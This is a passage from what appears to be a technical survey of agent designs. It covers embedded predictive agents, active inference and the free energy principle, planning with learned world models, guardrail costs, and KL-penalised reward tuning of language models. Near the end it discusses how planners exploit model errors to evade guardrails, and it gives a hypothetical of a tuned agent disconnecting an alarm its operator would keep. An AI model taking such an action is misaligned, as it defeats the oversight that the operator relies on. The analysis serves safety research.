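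*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential rule by arguing that causal reasoning treats a choice as an intervention from outside the system, which is appropriate for an agent that really is outside. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it predicts, so it predicts less accurately if it ignores what its choice reveals about similar agents. It also gets a lower payoff, since two causal reasoners get 1 each and two evidential reasoners get 3 each.

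This doesn't settle the dispute. A causal reasoner can predict its copy, because once it has decided to defect, it expects the copy to defect too. But it denies that this prediction gives it a reason to cooperate. It can also grant that cooperative pairs earn more, while insisting that each member would have earned even more by defecting.

The dispute is easier to resolve for a designer than for an agent already playing the game. A developer about to deploy many copies of one system determines how all of them behave, so choosing a cooperative policy causes both players to get 3. Causal decision theory therefore also recommends building agents that cooperate with their copies. So a world model and a utility function don't fully specify an agent. Two agents with the same payoffs and equally good predictions may act differently because they evaluate actions by different rules, and the designer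 has to choose the rule as well.

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares have advocated, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the procedure that it and its copies all run. This also leads twins to cooperate. But the theory depends on what would follow if a fixed procedure had a different output from its actual one, and nobody has satisfactorily defined that mathematically. The embedded agents avoid this problem because they are uncertain which policy they are running.

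### Unlimited computing power

None of these agents is smaller than its world in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. The oracles remove the paradoxes of self-reference, but the agents still need unlimited computing power. Limit-computability helps little in practice because it puts no bound on how long a good approximation takes.

Wyeth once hoped that the theory of AIXI could be adapted to limited agents, but no longer does. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, and never has to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Wyeth also worries that a theory of unlimited embedded agents might not apply to anything, since every agent inside a computationally limited universe must be limited too. One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

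Limited agents will probably also lose the grain of truth, on which most of the guarantees depend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open whether the benefits would then fade gradually or disappear. Its agents must also share one oracle, whose answers already make their beliefs about each other consistent, and separately designed systems that meet for the first time have nothing equivalent.

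The calculation for the twins needs no oracle, and a real system could use it with a rough estimate of how similar another system is. But errors in that estimate can lower its payoff. If an agent thinks its moves will match another's with probability 0.8 and the true figure is 0.6, it will cooperate and get 1.8 on average, when defecting would have got it 2.6.

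## Active inference: goals written as probability distributions

AIXI and its embedded variants need more computing power than any physical system could have. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience. A brain can't apply Bayes's rule exactly to everything that might be happening around it, so active inference agents use approximate beliefs. They represent both what they want and what they expect as probability distributions over observations. In Levine's example, a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

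The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the main source of two ideas that are easy to confuse, the free energy principle and active inference. The free energy principle holds that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, from a virus to a person, behaves as if it were keeping its observations unsurprising by minimising variational free energy. Active inference is a method for building or modelling an agent that has a world model and a goal distribution, and that chooses its beliefs and actions by minimising free energies. The method might work well even if the principle turned out to have no real content, and a successful robot built this way would be little evidence that the principle explains how bacteria behave.

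### Free energy as a bound on surprise

Suppose the alarm has sounded and the operator is considering some belief $q$ about the machine's state $z$. Let $p(x,z)$ be the probability that the operator's world model gave in advance to the state $z$ together with the observation $x$. The variational free energy of the belief is

$$F(q,x) = \sum_z q(z)\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(x,z)}.$$

Since $p(x,z) = p(z \mid x)\,p(x)$, we can split the logarithm:

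$$F(q,x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \ln p(x).$$

The last term is the surprise of the observation, which doesn't depend on $q$. KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy is at least as large as the surprise. The two are equal only when $q$ is the belief that Bayes's rule gives. An agent that adjusts $q$ to lower its free energy therefore moves towards that belief.

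The operator expected an alarm with probability 0.26, so its surprise is 1.347. An operator who ignores it and still puts the probability of a fault at 0.2 has a free energy of

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.18} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.08} = 1.863.$$

Raising the probability to 0.692 brings this down to 1.347, the lowest possible value.

Bayes's rule is just as easy with two states, but a factory with fifty machines, each sound or faulty, has more than $10^{15}$ possible states, and Bayes's rule needs a sum over all of them to find $p(x)$. The first formula for $F$ doesn't contain $p(x)$, so an agent can minimize $F$ without computing that sum. It can consider only beliefs that treat the machines as independent, each described by fifty numbers, and look for the one with the lowest free energy. This belief will usually be somewhat wrong, for instance because it can't represent how a power surge damages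 several machines at once.

### Scoring actions by expected free energy

Once the alarm has sounded, no action can change that observation. To choose actions, the agent needs a score for observations that haven't arrived yet, and this is where the goal distribution $g$ comes in. The expected free energy of a policy is

$$G(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\ln g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t),$$

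and the agent prefers policies with a low score. The first sum is the expected surprise of the observations, measured against the goal distribution instead of the agent's forecast. The second is the expected information gain: $I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$ is the average KL divergence between the agent's belief about the state after seeing $x_t$ and its belief before. Levine points out that without the second sum, the agent would simply maximise expected utility, with $\ln g(x_t)$ added up over time as its utility function.

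Suppose the operator's only observation is the total bill, and the logarithm of $g$ is minus the bill, plus a constant that adds the same amount to every score. The goal distribution then gives a bill of 0 a probability of about 0.70 and a bill of 10 only 0.00003. After an alarm, the scores (without the constant) are:

| Action | Possible bills | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
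|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 or 0 | 6.923 | 0.617 | 6.306 |
| Repair | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Inspect | 4 or 1 | 3.077 | 0.617 | 2.460 |

Exact expected utility favours repairing, which has an expected cost of 3, compared with 3.08 for inspecting. Expected free energy favours inspecting, because the bill will reveal whether the machine was faulty. The expected cost of inspecting already accounts for everything the operator could do with the result, so the agent values the remaining 0.617 of information for its own sake. After an alarm, an expected-utility maximiser would pay up to 0.92 for an inspection, while this agent would pay up to 1.54.

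The agent's choice also depends on details that don't affect the owner. If the repair bill showed whether the mechanic had found a fault, repairing would be just as informative as inspecting. The score for repairing would fall to 2.383, and the agent would repair the machine.

Levine describes the information term as a substitute for planning that takes less computation. An exact planner works out which information will be useful later, whereas an active inference agent can value information one step ahead without knowing how it will be used. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an agent that can't plan far ahead. In the machine example, planning is easy, so the information term only makes the agent's choice more expensive.

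### How sharp should a goal be?

Now let the logarithm of $g$ be $-\gamma$ times the bill. A large $\gamma$ puts nearly all the goal distribution's weight on the lowest bill, and a small $\gamma$ makes the distribution almost flat. Each action's score is then $\gamma$ times its expected bill, minus the information gain, so the agent will pay up to $1/\gamma$ per unit of information. In the example, it inspects when $\gamma$ is below about 8 and repairs when $\gamma$ is higher.

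Multiplying a utility function by a positive number can change what an active inference agent does, but not what an expected-utility maximiser does. If the designer enters the costs in tenths of a unit (30 for a repair instead of 3), the agent stops inspecting after alarms. Scaling the costs down is a worse mistake, because if $\gamma$ is 0.1 and inspections are unavailable, the agent will run a machine that is probably faulty just to find out whether it is. The designer therefore has to choose both the goal and how much it matters compared with learning.

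*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) calls this setting the preference precision. The robot's goal is a bell curve centered on a preferred camera image, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. Halving the curve's width therefore quadruples the goal's weight.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) rearranges the formula to split expected free energy into "risk" and "ambiguity". Risk is the KL divergence between the agent's predicted observations and its goal distribution, and ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation if the agent knew the state. On this reading, the agent tries to match a distribution rather than get the best outcome as often as possible. Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 1. The agent would choose an action that costs 1 if the machine is faulty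 and nothing if it is sound over one that always costs nothing, because its expected information gain of 0.5 exceeds the expected cost of 0.2.

### The dark room

Organisms that minimise surprise might be expected to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher, respectively. Thornton presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how much raw sensations vary, the dark room is the best place to be, and the theory predicts very stupid behaviour. If surprise depends on the agent's model of the world, and the agent may have any model, then every behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the theory is true by definition.

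Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. Suppose an agent gives darkness a probability of 0.01 at each step and divides the rest equally among eight sights. Outdoors, where it sees all eight equally often, its average surprise is 2.09. In the dark room its observations never vary, but each has a surprise of 4.61, so the agent leaves. Animals that evolved in caves expect darkness, and they stay there.

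This reply works only if the agent has an expectation that evidence cannot change, and such an expectation functions as a preference. Suppose instead that the agent's probabilities come from a record of a hundred past steps, only one of them dark, and that it adds each new step to the record. If someone locks it in the dark for twelve steps, darkness becomes the least surprising thing it could see, and it no longer has a reason to leave. Defenders of the principle therefore suppose that evolution has fixed some expectations, such as a normal body temperature.

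*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* separates why animals avoid dull places from why they seek out new ones. Fixed expectations answer the first question. The information term in expected free energy addresses the second, because an animal has nothing more to learn from a room that never changes. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* concludes that preferences and expected free energy together solve the problem. They do solve it for an agent that is given both, but minimising surprise doesn't by itself supply either one.

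### Does the principle imply a desire for information?

The usual argument for expected free energy is that if everything that persists minimises free energy, a system that plans ahead must expect to go on minimising it, so it should choose policies with low free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the general idea but show that it doesn't lead to the usual formula for expected free energy. They take the formula for variational free energy, replace the agent's model with one biased towards its goals, and average over the observations that a policy would produce. They call the result the free energy of the future.

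It contains no reward for learning. With a goal distribution over bills and exact beliefs, it equals the expected surprise alone, which is 3 for repairing and 3.077 for inspecting, so the agent repairs the machine. Subtracting the expected information gain from it gives the expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy therefore rewards information "by construction".

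"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" also claims that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, because it includes a penalty for changing one's beliefs. Whether it does depends on where the goals enter the model. If the goals are a distribution over observations, as in the machine example, a decrease in the rest of the formula exactly cancels the penalty, so the agent neither seeks nor avoids information.

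Friston and other defenders have tried to derive expected free energy in other ways. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presents it as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future state. Millidge and colleagues find that it is normally a lower bound on the expected surprise of observations, so reducing it needn't reduce that surprise. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* derives it from the physics of a system's possible paths, but only for systems that meet additional constraints.

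Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account so far in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* They prove that planning with expected free energy is equivalent to minimising variational free energy plus several explicit correction terms. Some of these terms make the agent seek information, and another stops it from counting on luck. They treat the choice of corrections as a modelling decision, because different corrections produce different planners. This supports Millidge and colleagues on the main point, since a designer who wants an agent to value information has to add terms that make it do so.

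### Markov blankets and the charge of emptiness

The free energy principle also requires a boundary between a system and its surroundings. Friston defines this boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside from the outside. Once we know the values of these variables, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. For example, if the operator learns about the machine only through the alarm, the alarm reading separates the operator's beliefs from the machine's state.

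Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature uses "Markov blanket" for two things. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a statistical model a researcher has chosen. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be the real boundaries of organisms and minds. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can't settle philosophical questions about where a mind ends. Friston blankets might settle them, but they need strong theoretical assumptions that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't justify.

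The mathematics also had problems. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave a counterexample to the original version of the principle's central lemma and showed that different papers had defined the blanket in non-equivalent ways. They didn't conclude that the general idea was hopeless.

In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies by questioning the distinction between the two kinds of blanket and appealing to the instrumentalist view that scientific models are tools. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) uses blankets that can move and change to answer another objection, that a candle flame has no fixed boundary and constantly exchanges matter with the air. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites results that nearly all systems with enough dimensions have blankets, if the blankets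 need only be approximate. This protects the principle from counterexamples, but it also means that having a blanket hardly distinguishes an organism from anything else. The good regulator theorem for embodied agents is similarly broad, since it applies even to a doorstop.

The most common complaint is that no observation could refute the principle. Friston largely agrees. In the dark-room discussion, he says that such agents "can only exist if they can exist" and that the tautology is deliberate. He compares the tautology to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive, and says the principle characterises living things but is not a mechanism. He also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem to show that an agent becomes a model of its environment, though their proof establishes much less.

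The comparison with natural selection is partly fair. Biologists test particular hypotheses about what makes an animal fit, and neuroscientists can test particular hypotheses about what a brain expects. If one experiment establishes an expectation, researchers can use it to explain the results of another without circular reasoning. But such tests support or refute the particular model rather than the general principle. Clark considers it an open empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains and how much comes from accidents of evolution and culture. For someone designing an agent, the principle has the same weakness as Shah's utility functions. If every possible behaviour minimises surprise under some model, we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it minimises surprise.

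### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

The recipe is easier to test than the principle. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an active inference agent that learns simple video games from the screen. AXIOM assumes that the picture consists of objects, that they move along simple paths, and that they affect each other only occasionally. Its developers, mostly from the company VERSES, compared it with two reinforcement learning systems: BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which learns one. Each system played ten games for 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. The average total rewards were:

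| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

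AXIOM scored far higher than both baselines in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, using at most 1.6 million parameters compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. Both baselines outperformed AXIOM in Cross and Drive. In games where the baselines had learned nothing useful after 10,000 steps, they improved with more training.

Removing the information term raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. *AXIOM* explains that the term draws the agent towards situations that are informative but carry penalties. The agent's advantage must therefore come mainly from its assumptions about objects. These assumptions suit the games well because the same team designed both.

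Nuijten and colleagues tested the information terms more directly, by comparing their full method with versions that lacked some or all of them. In RockSample, a standard test in which an agent can check whether rocks are good before collecting them, the full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks and scored 4.01 on average over 1,000 runs. Every other version went straight to the exit and scored 1.00. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers, the full method succeeded 40.7% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the best partial version and 5.5% for a planner that only maximised expected reward.

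These differences are large, but the weaker planners planned as though they would never learn anything more about the rocks, so checking one had no value in their plans. An exact planner for partially observable problems would check rocks without any bonus, because a good reading makes a rock worth collecting. The results therefore fit Levine's view of the information term as a substitute for planning.

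Active inference also works on robots. Fujii and Murata trained a robot arm on human demonstrations of moving coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, sometimes with a lid hiding the pot's contents. They report high success rates across a variety of tasks, and the robot switched between exploring and pursuing its goal when the situation was uncertain. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on three simulated household tasks, its system beat the best earlier methods, including ones that learn separate skills by reinforcement learning. The system needed no prior training, but its designers gave it the objects' locations and a conventional route-finding program.

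*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that, in the wider literature, active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning, and most of its agents still need a learned world model and explicit planning. The evidence so far shows that active inference can produce good agents, especially when data is scarce and the designer knows a lot about the task, but not that they are good because they use the same formula for beliefs and goals.

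### When beliefs and preferences share a form

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents the common formula as an advantage. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward is outside the agent's inference, so the agent has no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward is right. If the goal is part of the agent's probabilistic model, the agent could in principle be uncertain about it and learn more. But somebody still has to specify what counts as evidence about the goal, since records of alarms and faults contain no such evidence.

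Writing goals and beliefs in the same form also lets wishes affect beliefs. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher whom Filan interviewed in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, thinks this happens in people. If the brain uses the same machinery for expecting and wanting, it should have some trouble telling the two apart, and wishful thinking should be its default. Someone who hopes to meet a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Kulveit suspects that many of the biases psychologists have catalogued come from this confusion.

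The machine example shows how it can happen in an artificial agent. Active inference often treats planning as finding the actions that are most probable given that the agent achieves its goals. Suppose an operator who has heard the alarm does this most directly, by multiplying the probability of each outcome by $e^{-\text{bill}}$ and adding up the results for each action. Running the machine scores 0.308, inspecting it 0.126 and repairing it 0.050, so the operator runs a machine that is probably faulty. Nearly all the weight for running comes from the case in which the machine is sound. In that calculation, the operator's wish for a low bill has lowered the believed probability of a fault from 0.692 to about 0.0001.

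Nuijten and colleagues call this problem optimistic inference, and one of their correction terms removes it by making the agent choose a policy that doesn't rely on good luck. Millidge and colleagues propose a different formula, the free energy of the expected future, in which the agent keeps an accurate model of what will happen alongside a biased copy that represents what it wants, and acts to reduce the divergence between them. Both proposals restore some of the separation between what the agent believes and what it wants.

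Beliefs can also turn into preferences. Kulveit gives the example of someone who learns that they usually wear a sweater in cold weather. Expecting to wear one leads them to pick it up on the way out, so the expectation works like a goal, even though evolution fixed only the expectation of a warm body. Kulveit suggests that the later stages of training a language model similarly fix some of its beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Learning preferences from experience can produce sensible habits, but it could also give an AI system goals that nobody chose. For example, a system that learned from a factory where machines were usually broken might come to treat breakdowns as the normal state to maintain.

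A designer can prevent this by keeping the goal distribution fixed while the world model learns, and by checking that learned expectations affect the score for actions only through the forecast. But the goal distribution usually covers only observations. Filan asks why an agent that expects to see its hand holding a cup wouldn't just look at a picture of its hand holding one. Kulveit answers that such convincing pictures are rare, and that people might fall for them more often if the pictures were easy to make. An agent that could make such pictures would need a goal that refers to the cup itself rather than to observations of it.

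## Building an agent from a learned predictor

An active inference agent encodes its goals in the same probabilistic model as its beliefs. Engineers more often train a large network only to predict and add a goal afterwards. A robot can use its learned world model to search for actions whose predicted result resembles what its operator wants. With a language model, developers usually skip the search and use rewards to make the model more likely to produce the text they want.

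### Searching a learned world model

The standard search method is model predictive control, which engineers used long before they had neural networks. At each step, the controller generates many action sequences, simulates each one with its model and scores the predicted result. It carries out only the first action of the best-scoring sequence, observes what happened and plans again.

Replanning corrects for surprises, but in its simplest form each plan is a fixed list of moves, so the planner assigns no value to information. In the faulty-machine example, inspecting first is best because the operator can respond to the result. A planner that compares fixed lists would calculate an expected cost of 3 for "inspect, then run", 4 for "inspect, then repair" and 2 for running the machine without inspecting it, so it would skip the inspection.

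Early controllers relied on models that engineers wrote by hand. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model and matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance. The model predicted only rewards, good moves and the value of positions, and a tree search used these predictions to choose each move. The Dreamer systems instead train a policy on experience simulated by a learned world model, and the finished policy acts without searching. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed sequence of training tasks.

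*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied planning to robot arms. The system follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It predicts a compressed representation of the next image instead of its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a second network, $P$, to predict how the representation will change when the arm moves. They trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards or labels for success.

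The operator gives the robot its goal as a photograph. If $z$ is the representation of the current camera image, $s$ the position of the arm and $z_g$ the representation of the photograph, a sequence of actions $a_{1:T}$ has the cost

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and desired representations. To find a cheap sequence, the planner uses the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 candidates from a set of bell curves, keeps the best few, moves the curves towards them, and repeats this ten times. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates.

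The table gives success rates over 20 trials in two laboratories that contributed no training data. Octo, the comparison system, imitates human demonstrations directly.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
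| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For the pick-and-place tasks, the experimenters also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so they did part of the planning themselves. Planning further ahead is hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate photographs and trained much larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. The 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 60%, 30% and 21%. Prediction error fell so regularly with training compute that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the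 larger ones.

Better prediction didn't always improve planning. When Zholus and colleagues trained their models to predict only two steps ahead, small models often beat large ones at reaching around an obstacle. Larger models regained their advantage when trained on ten-step predictions. The fitted curves suggest that the largest models are close to the lowest error they can reach with the current data and training method, so further gains may have to come from something other than larger models. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects and reports 86.1% success on a set of robot-arm planning tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to Assran and colleagues' model.

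Dreamer 4, the latest Dreamer system, learned to play Minecraft entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video from the players' actions, then learned to imitate those actions and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by practising inside its own predictions. In one-hour episodes of the real game, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. Finding a diamond takes a human player about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

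Hafner and colleagues kept the agent's goals out of its predictions. Information about the current task reaches the policy but not the part of the network that predicts the next frame, so a task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions. They also trained the predictions on ordinary play, because training on selected successes would have made the model too optimistic. Both measures guard against the wishful thinking that can arise when an agent handles beliefs and goals together.

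The same agent can either search or act directly. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the agent can act on its first proposal or compare the predicted results of several before choosing.

### Guardrails as fixed costs

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI, and considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. LeCun also argues that planners would be easier to control. In LeCun's 2022 proposal, the agent's cost function has a trainable part, which estimates future costs, and a fixed part, which learning can't change. Designers could put safety constraints, or guardrails, in the fixed part. The agent would choose actions that minimise

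$$C(a_{1:T}) = C_{\text{task}}(\hat z) + \sum_i w_i\, G_i(\hat z),$$

where $\hat z$ stands for the predicted states, each $G_i$ measures how badly they violate one guardrail, and $w_i$ is that guardrail's weight.

Suppose a robot has to carry a part across a workshop. The short route takes 10 seconds and the long one 14, and the robot's objective sets a penalty of 1 for each second and 1,000 for hitting a person. If the robot's model gives the short route a 1% chance of a collision, that route's expected penalty is $10 + 10 = 20$, so the robot takes the long route. A robot that imitates careful people might do the same, but nobody could point to the part of its network that made it careful. The designer can read an explicit guardrail like the collision penalty and change its weight, and it still applies when the operator gives the robot a new task.

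However, the guardrail applies to the predicted future. If the model underestimates the chance of a collision at 0.1%, the short route's total cost is only 11 and the robot takes it. The guardrail also has to recognise a collision in the network's internal representation. A designer would probably have to train a detector for this, so the formula would be fixed, but what counts as a collision would depend on learning. Any harm the designer forgot to list adds nothing to the total. LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers achieved by gradually improving working designs, but that approach requires early failures to be survivable.

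### When search finds the model's mistakes

A planner that picks the plan its model scores highest tends to pick plans the model overrates. Suppose the model gives a perfect score to one plan in a hundred that will actually fail, and correctly scores all the others as less than perfect. A planner that considers ten plans will choose one of these failing plans about 10% of the time, and a planner that considers 300 will choose one about 95% of the time.

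Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and tested the plan after each round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the model's predicted cost kept falling. After 60 rounds, success was 28%. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

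In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

The model's predictions barely helped identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best measure that Tian and colleagues computed from the predictions scored 0.63, and the predicted cost scored 0.51 to 0.55. The planner had chosen the bad plans because the model predicted that they would succeed. Restricting actions to the range in the training data removed some failures in the two-room task, but none in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. There the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

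Tian and colleagues' remedy uses a small network to estimate the movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%. Much of the trouble in that task came from position labels in the training data that didn't match the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

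*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes another remedy, which is to retrain the model on the situations that its planner's proposals lead to. This requires trying those proposals to see what they really do, which is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous with a real robot. Replanning after each action also helps, but only if the first action does no lasting damage.

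These results matter for guardrails because a planner that minimises total cost also searches, in effect, for plans whose guardrail costs the model underestimates. For a guardrail to work, the model has to be accurate about the unusual plans that a long search will find, so testing it on typical behaviour isn't enough.

### Tuning a text predictor by reward

A language model trained only to predict text gives each text $x$ a probability $\pi_0(x)$. Developers who want it to be helpful can score its texts with a reward $r(x)$, often from a second network trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. But if they only maximise the expected reward, the best policy is to produce the highest-scoring text every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences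 perfectly.

The usual solution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers call the base model. The tuned model $\pi$ then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how much it matters. To find the best $\pi$, we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

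$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, so let $Z$ be their total and divide each of them by it. This gives a probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for sequences of an agent's states.

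Suppose the base model gives an answer that earns a reward of 1 with probability 10%, and an answer that earns 0 with probability 90%. When $\beta = 0.5$, the weights are $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.739$ and 0.9, so the probability of the rewarded answer rises to $0.739/1.639$, or 45%.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 0 |
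| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the scale of the reward matters, as it does in active inference. The reward can make a very unlikely text likely, but not one to which the base model assigns zero probability. When $\beta = 0.1$, a text with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model becomes as probable as all other texts combined if its reward is 1.38 higher than theirs.

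### In what sense this is Bayesian

Bayes's rule also multiplies prior probabilities by a factor and rescales them. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret the base model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the reward changes the odds as much as evidence that is 7.4 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

The arithmetic is the same, but the "evidence" is an assumption that the text scores well on the reward, not an observation. If raters reward the answer "the machine is faulty" because they like cautious answers, the tuned model will give it 45% of the time, although the machine is no more likely to be faulty. The base model's probabilities were forecasts of what people would write. Tuning adds the influence of what somebody wanted to read, so a proper scoring rule would no longer favor the resulting probabilities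 as forecasts of human writing.

Korbak and colleagues value this interpretation because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One could reach the target without tuning by sampling from the base model and discarding some of the results. In the example, keeping every rewarded answer and 13.5% of the others ($e^{-2}$) again makes the rewarded answer 45% of what remains. If a system behaves badly, its developers can ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it.

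In practice, training only approximates the target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. The paper cites a finding that, for the same divergence, the penalty yields more measured reward but no more of what the developers wanted.

The Bayesian interpretation is part of a wider approach called control as inference, in which an agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions it must have taken. When applied to complete outcomes, this is the optimistic inference that led the operator to run a machine that was probably faulty. Tuning with a KL penalty avoids this mistake because it can change only the operator's choice, not the machine's state. If the base policy is equally likely to run or repair the machine after an alarm, the reward is minus the bill,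 and $\beta = 1$, the best tuned policy runs the machine 2% of the time.

### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty is also meant as a safety measure. If the reward is slightly wrong, pursuing it too hard may produce behaviour nobody wanted, and staying close to a model of human behaviour should prevent this. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models of the time used this method, and argued that it would be unreliable for a more capable agent.

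The reason is that the base model only imitates the people it learned from. Suppose a trusted operator would never disconnect the alarm, but the records don't cover the current situation, so a careful imitator gives disconnection a probability of 0.01. The KL divergence between a policy that always disconnects the alarm and the imitator is then only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, although the divergence between that policy and the operator is infinite.

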